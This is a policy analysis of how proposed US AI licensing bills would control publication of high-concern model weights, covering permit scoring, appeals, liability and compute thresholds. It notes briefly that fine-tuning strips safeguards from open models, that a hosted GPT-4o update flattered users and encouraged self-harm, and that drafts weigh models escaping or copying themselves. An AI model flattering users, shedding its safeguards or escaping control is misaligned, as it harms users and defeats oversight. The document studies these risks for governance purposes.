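# Restrictions on publishing model weights in the high-concern tiers of proposed AI licensing laws

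## Model weights, open release and licensing by tier

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Some developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Several proposed laws would remove that choice for the most capable models. They sort models into tiers by how dangerous they seem, and in the upper tiers nobody could hold, share or publish weights without the government's permission.

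The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, drafted two AI licensing laws before it ran out of money in 2025. Both are model legislation, text that members of Congress may borrow from, and Congress has enacted neither. The main rival view is that regulators should judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already obtain.

### What publication hands over

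Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Training produces the model's weights, which are stored in files that are easy to copy. With a hosted model, those files stay on the developer's servers, and users receive only the model's answers, through a chatbot or a programming interface (an API). Anthropic offered Claude 4 this way. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone may download.

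These models are usually not "open source", though people often call them that. Meta, for instance, attaches restrictive licence terms to Llama and does not release the training code. For a law about weights, however, the distinction that matters is between letting people download a model and hosting it for them. A legislator could write this into a statute as Dean W. Ball's draft does, for example, by listing open-weights release and hosted inference (answering requests through an API or a user interface) as separate "distribution modes".

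A developer loses most of its power over a model when it releases the weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer of a hosted model can update the safety filters, cut off access, monitor how people use the system, or shut it down entirely. Once users have downloaded the weights, they can copy, modify and share the model without the developer's knowledge.

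A developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall weights it has released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot roll back those copies or make anyone install a corrected version. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Writers have made this point since at least 2023, when *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warned that open release has no "undo"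 function, and it is not really in dispute. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found the evidence of added danger thin for several kinds of misuse, but they too list the inability to rescind access among the distinctive properties of open models.

Some safeguards are filters outside the model that check requests and answers, and anyone running a private copy can leave them off. Developers train other safeguards into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove these. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can therefore only hope to make removal difficult. Thousands of open-weight text models already circulate in versions fine-tuned to remove their safeguards.

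Still, this is a difference of degree. Users also get around the safeguards on hosted models with carefully written prompts, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that fine-tuning services for closed models raise similar problems. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such filtering as ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

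The developer of a hosted model can check its customers' identities, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. A person with downloaded weights may run them on a home computer, on rented cloud machines or through a company that specialises in hosting models, and by default the developer observes none of this. A developer might arrange some monitoring with the specialised hosts, which at least know which models they are serving, but a private machine has no host to arrange it with. Researchers also struggle to find out how far a model has spread and what people do with it. Open models tend to pass through many hands, often in several countries, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it hard to say who is accountable when one of them causes harm.

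Developers can also lose control of weights they never chose to publish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but AI data centres were unlikely to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have the same access as someone who downloaded published weights, possibly to a more capable model. Lawmakers concerned about weights therefore have a reason to regulate possession and security as well as publication.

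Open release also has real benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models that published studies relied on. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Smaller firms and poorer countries can build on a system they could never afford to train, which increases competition among makers of AI products. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Users can adapt it to a neglected language or to legal drafting, and they can decide what it should and should not do instead of leaving that to the developer. Kapoor and colleagues, who make most of these arguments, caution that much research needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom release, and that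 those developers generally lack the user feedback that closed companies use to improve their products.

### Approval, reporting and liability

A licensing regime forbids an activity until a public body approves it. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until the regulator has cleared it. Most recent American law on advanced AI instead requires disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are written plans for handling the dangers of their models. Its examples include California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A pure reporting duty lets the public and the authorities know what a developer is doing, but gives no official the power to refuse permission. Liability also lets the developer proceed without approval, but makes it pay if harm follows. Under strict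 liability, it pays even if it was careful.

The best reason to require approval before release is that release can't be undone. Reporting works well when someone can act on the report. A developer that discloses an alarming test result can quickly withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall published weights. Liability still helps somewhat, because the prospect of paying damages makes a developer careful before release. But a court has to find the responsible party among everyone who modified and redistributed the model, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay.

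Requiring approval in advance makes harmless applicants wait along with the dangerous ones. It also gives officials a power that they may use badly, and officials in the United States may already be using a similar power without a licensing statute. In August, when three states had enacted laws on safety frameworks, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, developers need approval in advance but have no published criteria for getting it.

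Tiers are meant to limit the burden of licensing to models that warrant it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk tier as a category, based on expected harm, that specifies in advance the precautions and responses for the systems in it. The drafts on AI licensing use the term "concern", and a model's concern tier depends on its abilities, the amount of computation used to train it, or both.

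### The Center for AI Policy and its four tiers

Thomas Larsen (2023) announced the Center for AI Policy in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* on 28 August. Larsen, a former technical researcher in AI safety, was its first director, and Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who later succeeded him, was in charge of legislation. They said openly that they were motivated by the risk of human extinction. The Center wanted to build what it called "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government through a federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor the hardware behind them and have emergency powers to halt development. It thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years.

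The Center for AI Policy's first attempt to define these models drew criticism for covering too many. A model fell under the licensing authority if it met any one of several criteria, such as training on more than a trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) or scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Commenters under the Center's announcement pointed out that the token criterion covered nearly every recent open language model, including Llama 2, then the best of them. One counted 3,276 models on Hugging Face with Llama 2 in their names. Another observed that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70% on MMLU and were "laughably far from threats".

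Larsen gave way and removed the trillion-token measure. Giving his personal opinion on open models, he said the Center, the group he had founded and which wanted licensing, would exempt existing ones because putting them "back in the box" was intractable. It wanted to keep the open frontier from advancing, since he considered it dangerous to publish the weights of models at the level of the best systems of the day. Asked why the threshold was 70%, he made the marginal-risk argument that regulating anything weaker than Llama 2, which scored 68.9%, would achieve little when anyone could use Llama 2 instead.

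He granted that probably no current model could cause a catastrophe. The line marked where government could refuse a release, and he had deliberately set it well short of catastrophe. He worried partly that if governments did one day stop AI progress, somebody might carry on from the best open model, so he was reluctant to give up the power to cap that model's abilities. This position is coherent but legally demanding, since officials would have to refuse a release that is not yet dangerous because of what others might later build on it.

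Larsen also said that the Center for AI Policy planned to move to tiers, with reporting duties at the bottom and licences only higher up. The Center published a draft with this structure, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the draft section by section in *RTFB* and quoted its definitions, which are summarised below. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.

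| Tier | Models it covers | Initial test | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-concern (Tier 1) | No abilities likely to pose major security risks | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium-concern (Tier 2) | A small chance of acquiring at least one ability that could pose such risks | At least 10^24 FLOP, if no higher tier applies | Registration of the training plan, then monthly tests |
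| High-concern (Tier 3) | At least one ability that could pose such risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier | A score of 80% on any of the benchmarks named in the draft | Permits, including one for the weights |
| Extremely high-concern | For the regulator to define within 12 months | None yet | Deployment rules, due within 30 months |

The bill combined all the legal tools described above, with reporting in Tier 2, licensing from Tier 3 up, and strict liability for harm. It also exempted existing systems, as Larsen had promised.

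The bill's threshold of 10^24 FLOP was low even for its time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk from 10^25, and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order used 10^26, a hundred times higher than the bill. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that sees no strong technical basis for such thresholds, the first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3 in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above it by 2030. Mowshowitz, who liked much of the bill, thought 10^24 should have been higher. The low threshold did limited harm, however, because crossing it led only to registration and tests. A Tier 2 developer needed permits only if its model reached 80% on one of the benchmarks, at which point it also had to stop training and report to the regulator.

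For open models, the phrase "at or very near the frontier" matters more. It puts a model in Tier 3 even without any sign of a dangerous ability, on the ground that nobody fully understands the newest systems yet. A developer could therefore need a permit to publish weights simply because its model was among the best. Whether today's open models would qualify depends on how "very near" is interpreted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of them.

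The top tier had no definition, only a list of factors for the regulator to consider when writing the rules. The list included whether the system's basic design is safe, whether mathematical proofs show that it is robustly aligned (that it will reliably act as its makers intend), and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself without human help. Mowshowitz answered no to every item, with a small reservation about future proofs and designs. He read the tier as a formal way of telling developers that they could not deploy a system any time soon if it was past some point still to be set.

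## How the Center for AI Policy's drafts control high-concern weights

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would require developers to get separate permits for a Tier 3 model's hardware, training run, weights and deployment. A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would issue them. The draft doesn't explicitly forbid publishing Tier 3 weights, and it includes a clause specifically for open-source systems, but Mowshowitz concluded that it rules out publication because an open release can't meet most of the standards the agency would apply.

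His commentary is also the source for the clauses described below. He quotes parts of the draft but paraphrases most of it, so its exact wording could change some of the conclusions.

### Four permits for one model

The hardware permit covers one collection of machines, and a developer that substantially adds to them has to apply again. The training permit covers one system with the features its developer declared in advance. Mowshowitz couldn't work out what counts as a feature. He asked Google's chatbot Gemini, which guessed that even a new button for clearing the chat history would count, but a speed improvement, which matters more for safety, would not.

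The weights permit lets its holder possess only one particular set of weights. The deployment permit covers the final version of the model and a specific set of users, and a substantial change to either requires a new application.

These terms suit a hosted model, but a developer that publishes weights can't control who uses the model or how they change it. Mowshowitz assumes that fine-tuning a Tier 3 model would itself need a permit. If so, after one popular open release, thousands of people would need the agency's approval to fine-tune their own copies.

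The draft would let people building harmless specialised systems, such as weather forecasts, fraud detection or search engines, use a fast-track form of under two pages. Mowshowitz wanted access to this form to depend more on what the underlying model can do than on what the applicant intends to do with it. His argument is reasonable for open weights, because a bank that fine-tuned a published Tier 3 model to spot fraud would still hold a general model with whatever abilities put it in Tier 3.

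Open-source applicants pay no application fee. The draft specifies no amounts, and Mowshowitz thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous, so the waiver probably saves them little. The exemption for existing systems matters much more because it covers every open model already in circulation when the law takes effect. It is unclear from his summary whether someone who substantially changes an exempt model would need permits for the modified version.

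### How the agency would score an application

The agency would write a scoring scheme, revise it as needed and grade each permit application against it. Meeting a list of conditions would not be enough to earn a permit. The draft supplies only the factors for the scheme. Some apply generally: the applicant's plan for liability insurance, its plan for detecting and reporting incidents, its record in forecasting what its models will be able to do, and its resources, abilities and reputation. The agency could also require outside audits, penetration testing (hired attempts to break into a system), limits on computing use, watermarks or insurance.

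Mowshowitz supports licensing, but this part made him uneasy. He worried that a developer might spend heavily on a model, collect as many points as it could and still not know what would get it approved. The reputation factor "could absolutely be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit", he wrote, or to locking out newcomers. He also saw why the drafters wanted discretion. If officials must approve everyone who technically qualifies, the rules have to be stricter for everyone to guard against applicants who follow the letter of the rules but ignore their purpose.

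For the weights permit, the draft adds four factors of its own:

- whether the applicant knows its customers' real identities;
- whether it can prevent theft of the weights;
- whether it limits access to people who hold the proper permits;
- how dangerous the weights are.

The weights factors look like the bigger obstacle to open release, though Mowshowitz discusses them only briefly and rests his case against it on the deployment factors. A download site could collect names, but not those of people who got their copy from somebody else. The question of theft no longer applies once the files are public. Publication also gives the weights to people without permits, so access can't be limited to permit holders. Only the last factor, the danger of the weights, could count in favour of an open release.

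If possessing Tier 3 weights requires a permit, then everyone who downloads them also needs one. Even a developer with a perfect application would therefore be offering the weights to people who could not legally possess them without their own permits. The agency could perhaps avoid this by treating the publisher's permit as covering all later holders, but Mowshowitz reports no provision for that, and it would make the access factor pointless. He does report that using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail plus fines.

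The identity factor caused a public dispute. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe denied that all open-source AI projects would have to track their users, citing the fee exemption and a duty on regulators to apply the safety rules fairly to open approaches.

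Chilson overstated his case, since the permits apply only from Tier 3 up and identity is one factor in a score. But Green-Lowe's answer is weak. A free application doesn't help a developer who will be rejected for lacking user identities, and applying a rule fairly to everyone doesn't mean that every applicant can meet it.

### Three judges and an appeal

Panels of three randomly chosen human judges, whom the draft calls "AI Judges", would decide the applications with help from private technical evaluators. A panel would have 60 days, though the draft allows for the agency falling behind. It could approve or refuse the application, attach conditions, or ask for revisions. An applicant that lost could appeal to a standing board, which could consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts.

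Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person. With dangerous AI, a wrong approval is the worse error, yet the company gets the extra chances. He would have preferred easier standards and fewer attempts.

His objection is strongest for open weights. The appeals board can reverse a wrongful refusal a few months later, with only some time lost for the developer, but after a wrongful approval the developer can publish the weights the same day, and no later ruling can recover them. The draft partly addresses this by giving a second official in the agency standing to challenge a head who isn't cautious enough. Jules Robins, who read the bill when Mowshowitz asked for volunteers, welcomed this provision. It would protect the public from a bad open release only if the challenge came before publication,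 or if the permit took effect after a delay.

The draft also makes it easier to tighten the rules than to relax them. The head of the agency would review by 1 September each year whether the Tier 3 thresholds were adequate. Mowshowitz wanted the review to also cover whether they were still necessary. A court could set aside a rule that made the scoring stricter only on clear and convincing evidence that setting it aside would pose no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a copy of Mowshowitz's post, called the rulemaking section "a sort of one-way ratchet" because the agency could make permits harder to get more or less at will but had to make formal findings before making them easier to get.

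A score of 80% on a fixed benchmark may be a frontier result when Congress passes the law but ordinary a few years later. Unless the agency raised the threshold, Tier 3 would include more unremarkable models each year, and their developers would still need permission to publish the weights.

### The open-source clause and Mowshowitz's objection

Section 8(k) of the draft requires the agency to consider fairly both the risks and the benefits of "open source frontier AI systems". The stated risk is that such a system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if somebody later discovers that it is dangerous. The stated benefit is the value to society of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. The section also rules out automatic determinations, so a panel would have to consider all the factors and could not refuse an application merely because the weights were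 open.

Mowshowitz discusses this clause under the heading "Open Model Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He counts eight considerations in the draft's list for deployment permits and argues that an open release fails five of them whatever its developer does. He thinks any reasonable list would give the same result, because the requirements assume that somebody stays in control of the model, and the point of open weights is that nobody does. He concludes that publishing the weights of a model dangerous enough for Tier 3 has to be illegal, and that the draft should have stated this. The developer might still share the model's source code or training data.

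His count is worth checking against the list.

- Evidence that the system is robustly aligned under plausible conditions. Mowshowitz gives an open release nothing here, because people can fine-tune the alignment away. For a published model, fine-tuning by strangers is surely a plausible condition. The developer could show how much work it takes to remove the safeguards, which might earn a little credit, but it couldn't show that they would hold.
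- A plan for traceability. If this means tracing text or images back to the model, a watermark might help, but whoever runs a private copy can often switch it off. If it means tracing users, the developer has no way to do it.
- A plan for preventing use in places without adequate AI safety laws. An open release fails completely. Mowshowitz doubts that the factor belongs on the list at all, since a developer with good precautions should be able to serve users anywhere, so perhaps this failure shouldn't cost much.
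- A plan for keeping later changes, such as fine-tuning and plug-ins, from making the system more dangerous. The developer can't control the changes, though a fair panel would give some credit for filtering the training data.
- A plan to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary. Some monitoring through hosting companies might be possible, but the developer can't shut down a copy on somebody's own machine, and this is the failure that matters most.
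- The danger that the system could advance AI research, or could survive and spread by itself. Mowshowitz counts this as two considerations. Here the answer depends on the model.
- Direct catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or hacking. This too depends on the model, but the panel would have to judge an open one with its safeguards removed.

The count of five failures is roughly right, allowing for some partial credit. An open release can therefore do well only on the considerations about how dangerous the model is, and a model that did well on those would seem not to belong in Tier 3.

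But a model can also land in Tier 3 merely for being at or very near the frontier, and months of testing might then show that it has no worrying abilities. Such a model would be a counterexample to Mowshowitz, who wrote that he couldn't see how a system could be high-concern under this structure and still be fine to share. Losing the ability to shut a model down matters less if the model can't do anything terrible. The ban on automatic determinations would matter in this case because it would require the panel to look at the test results before counting up the failures.

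Mowshowitz also said that no advocate of open weights had shown him even the beginnings of a plan for achieving the bill's aims without its restrictions. Filtering the training data is at least a start on such a plan. If a model never learned much virology, someone who strips out its refusals still gets little help with virology from it. It's harder to see how filtering would work for hacking, because the dangerous skill is largely ordinary programming skill, which customers want the model to have.

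This reply shows that the clause could allow some releases, though not many. It applies to models that are new and impressive but not dangerous, and it depends on tests that can show a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is much harder than showing that it has one. Mowshowitz is right about a model that reached Tier 3 because it can help with a bioweapon. Even if a model were harmless, everyone who possessed its Tier 3 weights would still need a permit.

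Another commenter under his post evidently read the clause as less strict than he did, saying they would have preferred "a strong stand against dangerous open-weight models".

### A developer applies to publish

Suppose a company called Alder plans to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publish the weights. That much computation puts the model in Tier 2, so Alder registers a training plan that states who will train the model, where, for what purpose and with what maximum amount of computation. The draft also asks for the finished system's benchmark scores in this registration, which puzzled Mowshowitz, since the system doesn't exist yet. Alder then tests the model every month. In the fifth month it scores 81% on one of the listed benchmarks. Alder stops training and reports the result, and it now has a Tier 3 model.

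To finish the run, Alder needs permits for its hardware and for the training. The factors for the hardware permit concern identity checks on the data centre's customers, cybersecurity and physical theft. For the training permit, Alder has to state the greatest abilities it intends the model to have and explain why those would be safe. It also has to predict how the abilities will develop and explain the theory behind that prediction, say what it will do if the theory is wrong (which may include halting completely), and describe how it would stop the model from escaping during training. None of this is harder for a company that plans an open release.

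The deployment permit covers the final version of the model, so Alder presumably can't apply for it until training ends. That means at least two rounds of applications, and about four months of waiting if every panel meets its 60-day deadline.

The draft sets no pass mark or weighting for the factors, so this arithmetic is only an illustration. If each of the eight deployment considerations is worth one point and Alder's tests go perfectly, Alder scores 3 out of 8. It gets all three points for the absence of dangerous abilities and none for the five matters it can't control.

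A rival might host a model that could help somebody make a bioweapon, advance AI research and copy itself to other machines. It would get no points for danger, but its excellent controls would earn it 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. A simple points system would rank this dangerous model above the harmless one. Mowshowitz worried that officials would approve applications for ticking seven boxes out of ten, and this example suggests his worry was justified.

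The agency could avoid this by giving more weight to danger. If each of the three danger considerations counts for *w* points and each of the other five counts for one, a harmless open model scores 3*w* out of a possible 3*w* + 5. To reach 50%, *w* must be at least 5/3; 60% requires at least 2.5, and 75% at least 5. So whether the 2024 draft permits any open release in Tier 3 would depend largely on a few numbers that Congress would leave to the agency.

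Even if the agency chooses scoring weights that favour Alder and the panel is inclined to approve, the panel still has to decide on the permit for the model weights, where Alder does badly on identities and access. The panel might offer a compromise in which Alder gives the model weights to a named group of researchers, each with their own permit. The deployment permit would suit this arrangement because it covers a specific set of users. But this wouldn't be an open release, and Mowshowitz complained that most of section 8(k) amounts to asking whether an open-source system would be acceptable if it weren't really open source.

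If Alder accepted the compromise and published the weights anyway, it would knowingly violate the conditions of its permit. The draft makes that a felony, and Mowshowitz says felonies carry 10 to 25 years in prison.

Even if the judges fully approved an open release, Alder would still have to consider the draft's strict liability rules, which explicitly rule out open source as a defence. Unforeseeable misalignment is no defence either. The agency may also require insurance, in which case Alder would need an insurer willing to cover anything anyone does with the model, on machines Alder can't see, with no way to recall it. Such a policy might be very expensive or unavailable, which could prevent the release despite the approval.

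### Which open models would have reached Tier 3

Whether a model leaves Tier 1 depends only on its training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token of training text. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. The developers of several well-known open-weight models have published both the parameter count and the number of training tokens.

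| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Tier by compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10^25 | 2 |

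Llama 2 falls just under the threshold, which is consistent with Larsen's view that there was little point in regulating it. DeepSeek's R1 was built by further training DeepSeek-V3, so it used at least as much computation as V3 and belongs in Tier 2 or higher.

Whether the others would rise to Tier 3 depends on the benchmarks, which Mowshowitz doesn't list. If the Center kept MMLU, the general-knowledge test from its first attempt at a definition, all three would qualify easily, since each scores above 85%. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 would qualify despite using less than a tenth of the computation that went into Llama 3.1 405B. R1 arguably also met the other test, being at or very near the frontier, in January 2025, when it came close to the best American reasoning models. With MMLU on the list, the draft would have required permits for most of the important open releases of 2024 and 2025, long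 before any of them could do something catastrophic.

In practice the clause for existing systems would now exempt all of these models.

### Extremely high-concern systems

Section 9 of the draft covers the class above Tier 3, extremely high-concern systems. The agency's deadline for defining the class comes 18 months before its deadline for the deployment rules. Between those deadlines, the agency could recognise a system as extremely high-concern without having rules for deploying it. A cautious agency would presumably refuse permits until the rules were ready.

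In writing those rules, the agency would have to consider, among other factors, whether a system is inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to threaten national security. A commercially successful advanced AI system would probably not meet that description, because speeding up science and engineering is much of what people want such systems for.

Section 9 treats open and hosted models more evenly than the Tier 3 rules do. The Tier 3 deployment factors mostly concern what the developer will keep doing after release, such as monitoring, tracing and shutting down, while the section 9 factors concern the system itself, such as an inherent inability to help with weapons of mass destruction. That inability would hold wherever the model runs, so a developer of open weights could in principle pass on the same terms as a developer of a hosted model, provided the inability survived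 fine-tuning.

In practice this does not help open models. Mowshowitz pointed out that a system might pass some of these tests by not being very capable, but in that case the agency had probably misclassified it. He thought systems that belong in the high-concern class would fail whether their weights were open or closed. He complained that the drafters had left the threshold blank, since it could turn out far too high or far too low, and thought they should at least have suggested a figure.

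### What changed in 2025

Before the Center revised its bill, it published a study of open models that took a softer line. Wilson and Hine (2025), in *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance*, compared four policies, including a broad export control meant to keep American open models from China by requiring every user of every open model to pass an identity check. They rejected this control because they thought the checks would badly disrupt people building specialised applications, would probably do little to stop misuse in China and would do nothing about misuse at home. They also thought the added danger from open models was too unclear to justify so much disruption. Wilson worked for the Center, whose bill a year earlier had made customers' identities a factor in the weights permit, though only for Tier 3.

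They preferred to have developers assess the risks of each model before opening it and have independent auditors check the assessment. The developer would then choose a form of release to match, without needing an official's permission. For example, it might publish most models without conditions but ask academics for an institutional email address before giving them a model with chemical and biological knowledge.

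The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced its second bill, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April. The bill kept permits but had private firms do much of the assessment. Independent auditors would examine a frontier system and certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent catastrophic outcomes. A small government office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit. If the audit didn't satisfy it, the office could block deployment or demand further safeguards before issuing a permit. In an appeal for donations that spring, Green-Lowe called the new version more "Republican-friendly", with more reliance on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

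He wanted audits to be compulsory because outside evaluators have little bargaining power when they can test a model only with the developer's permission. Evaluators already test some models this way, but they often get a preview version that lacks some of the final model's abilities, and they get it late. A legal requirement would let them insist on testing the final model.

The second bill covers far fewer developers. It exempts those that spend less than $1 billion on training and those that make narrow systems. Since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, many developers of open-weight models would be exempt, including some whose models the 2024 draft would probably have placed in Tier 3. If the threshold applies to a developer's total spending rather than the cost of one model, companies such as Meta and OpenAI would probably still be covered. But DeepSeek put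 the cost of V3's main training run at under $6 million, and even if its total spending was many times that, it could still be well below $1 billion.

In its announcement, the Center mentions permits only for deployment, and doesn't mention open weights or a separate permit for possessing them. If publishing weights counts as deployment under the bill, a large developer would need an audit and a permit before an open release. Otherwise, the developer could publish without either, and the bill would be strict about hosted models but wouldn't cover open ones, which nobody can withdraw. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted that, so publishing weights probably counts as deployment.

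On that reading, the difficulty Mowshowitz found in the first draft recurs in the audit. The auditor must certify that sufficient safeguards exist, but users can remove the safeguards on an open model. Green-Lowe wanted auditors to see the final version of a model, but an open model has none. An honest auditor would therefore have to disregard refusals and filters and assess what the model could do for someone who had worked hard to remove them. A model that was harmless under those conditions could be certified. The new bill no longer seems to require everyone who downloads such a model to hold a permit, so publishing it could be lawful, which was doubtful under the 2024 draft.

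The liability rules would still give a large developer reason to hesitate before publishing weights. The bill makes a model's developer, the maker of a plug-in and a user each liable for the whole of the damage if they all contribute to a catastrophe. Green-Lowe wanted to stop developers from passing the blame to partners with no money. Groups of private citizens could sue only over a disaster that had cost them at least $1 billion, but the federal government could sue on the public's behalf when a model created a major security risk. A developer that published weights could owe the full cost of a disaster that began with a stranger's changes to its model, even if it had passed its audit and held a permit.

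## Bans, charters and release duties in other proposals

The Center for AI Policy's drafts control publication through permits. Other American proposals, none of which is law, would make publication a crime, let an official veto it, or let the developer decide and hold the developer responsible afterwards.

Most of the other proposals start at a much higher compute threshold than the Center's 10^24 FLOP. Alder's model, at 5 × 10^24, would fall below every compute threshold their drafters have put a figure on. So suppose Alder trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of $250 million, and again wants to publish the weights.

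### Gladstone AI's proposed ban

Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the US government on AI risks, published its Action Plan in March 2024. The State Department had commissioned the plan but did not adopt it as policy. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that the plan proposed two limits on computation, both to be set by a new federal agency. Congress would make it illegal to train a model above the higher limit, and developers would need the agency's permission to train or deploy a model above the lower one. As an example, the plan suggested that the ban could begin just above the computation used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which were then among the most capable models.

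The plan separately recommends that the authorities urgently consider outlawing the release of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for violators. Under such a law, a company with the agency's permission could sell access to a model but would commit a crime by publishing its weights. Mowshowitz thought the Center's draft had the same effect and should have stated it openly.

Still, this is only advice to consider a ban, and legislators would have to write most of the law themselves. They would have to define "powerful" before anyone could be jailed under it, and decide whether downloading the weights is an offence and what happens to copies already in circulation. By most estimates, Alder's successor used several times the computation of GPT-4, so under the plan's own example Alder could not legally have trained it, let alone published it.

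### A veto in the Commerce Department

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616; U.S. Senate, 2024) on 19 December 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It explicitly addresses open release, and its full text remains in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or built for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the bill defines "deploy" as "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a model outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open source covered frontier artificial intelligence model". The definition is less clear about hosted models, which arguably never leave the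 developer's custody, though the drafters surely meant to include them.

Before deploying the model, Alder would have to run a test designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and send in the results with a written notice. The Under Secretary who heads the office may then open a review, which must finish within 90 days. If the review finds "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment. Alder could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each taking up to 90 days. Someone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to 10 years in prison, and breaking any of the bill's rules can cost up to $1 million a day.

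S. 5616 reverses the default in the Center's 2024 draft, under which Alder can't publish until a panel approves. The bill lets Alder publish unless the Under Secretary objects, and it doesn't require the Under Secretary to review anything.

The bill doesn't expressly make Alder wait for the review, either. It requires a test and a notice before deployment, and forbids deploying a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited. On a literal reading, Alder could send the notice in the morning and post the weights that afternoon. The drafters probably expected regulations to add a waiting period, since the bill lets the Secretary set timelines for these duties. But a review of open weights can't work without one, so the bill itself should have required it.

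Open models would fare better under the review than under the Center's scoring scheme. The review covers only the five named kinds of risk, not whether the developer can trace users or shut the model down. The only safety techniques the office can require are those used during development and training, such as screening the training data. These are the most likely to keep working after the weights are published. Alder would probably fail if its case relied on the model's refusals, but it would have a fair chance if it had kept the dangerous material out of the training data.

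The test also has to measure how far a model raises risk above a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create one of these threats "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". This is an unusual version of marginal risk, because the baseline includes web searches, textbooks and smaller AI models but excludes other models above 10^26, even if their weights have been on the internet for a year. If a rival had already published a covered model just as good at virology as Alder's, the office would still compare Alder's model with what people could do without any covered model.

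Once a model's weights are published, the bill would put duties on some downloaders but not others. It counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, however little work or money that takes. A student who fine-tuned Alder's published model to write better Welsh would therefore have to run the federal test and notify the Commerce Department before posting the result. Someone who only reposted Alder's original files would not be a developer, and reposting seems not to count as deployment, because the bill defines "deploy" as something only developers do. This would apply even to stolen weights that the Under Secretary had prohibited Alder from releasing, although other laws might cover the theft.

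The threshold would have exempted Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, while the Center's draft could have required permits for all three. Only Congress could have lowered the threshold, though the Commerce Department could have recommended changes every two years.

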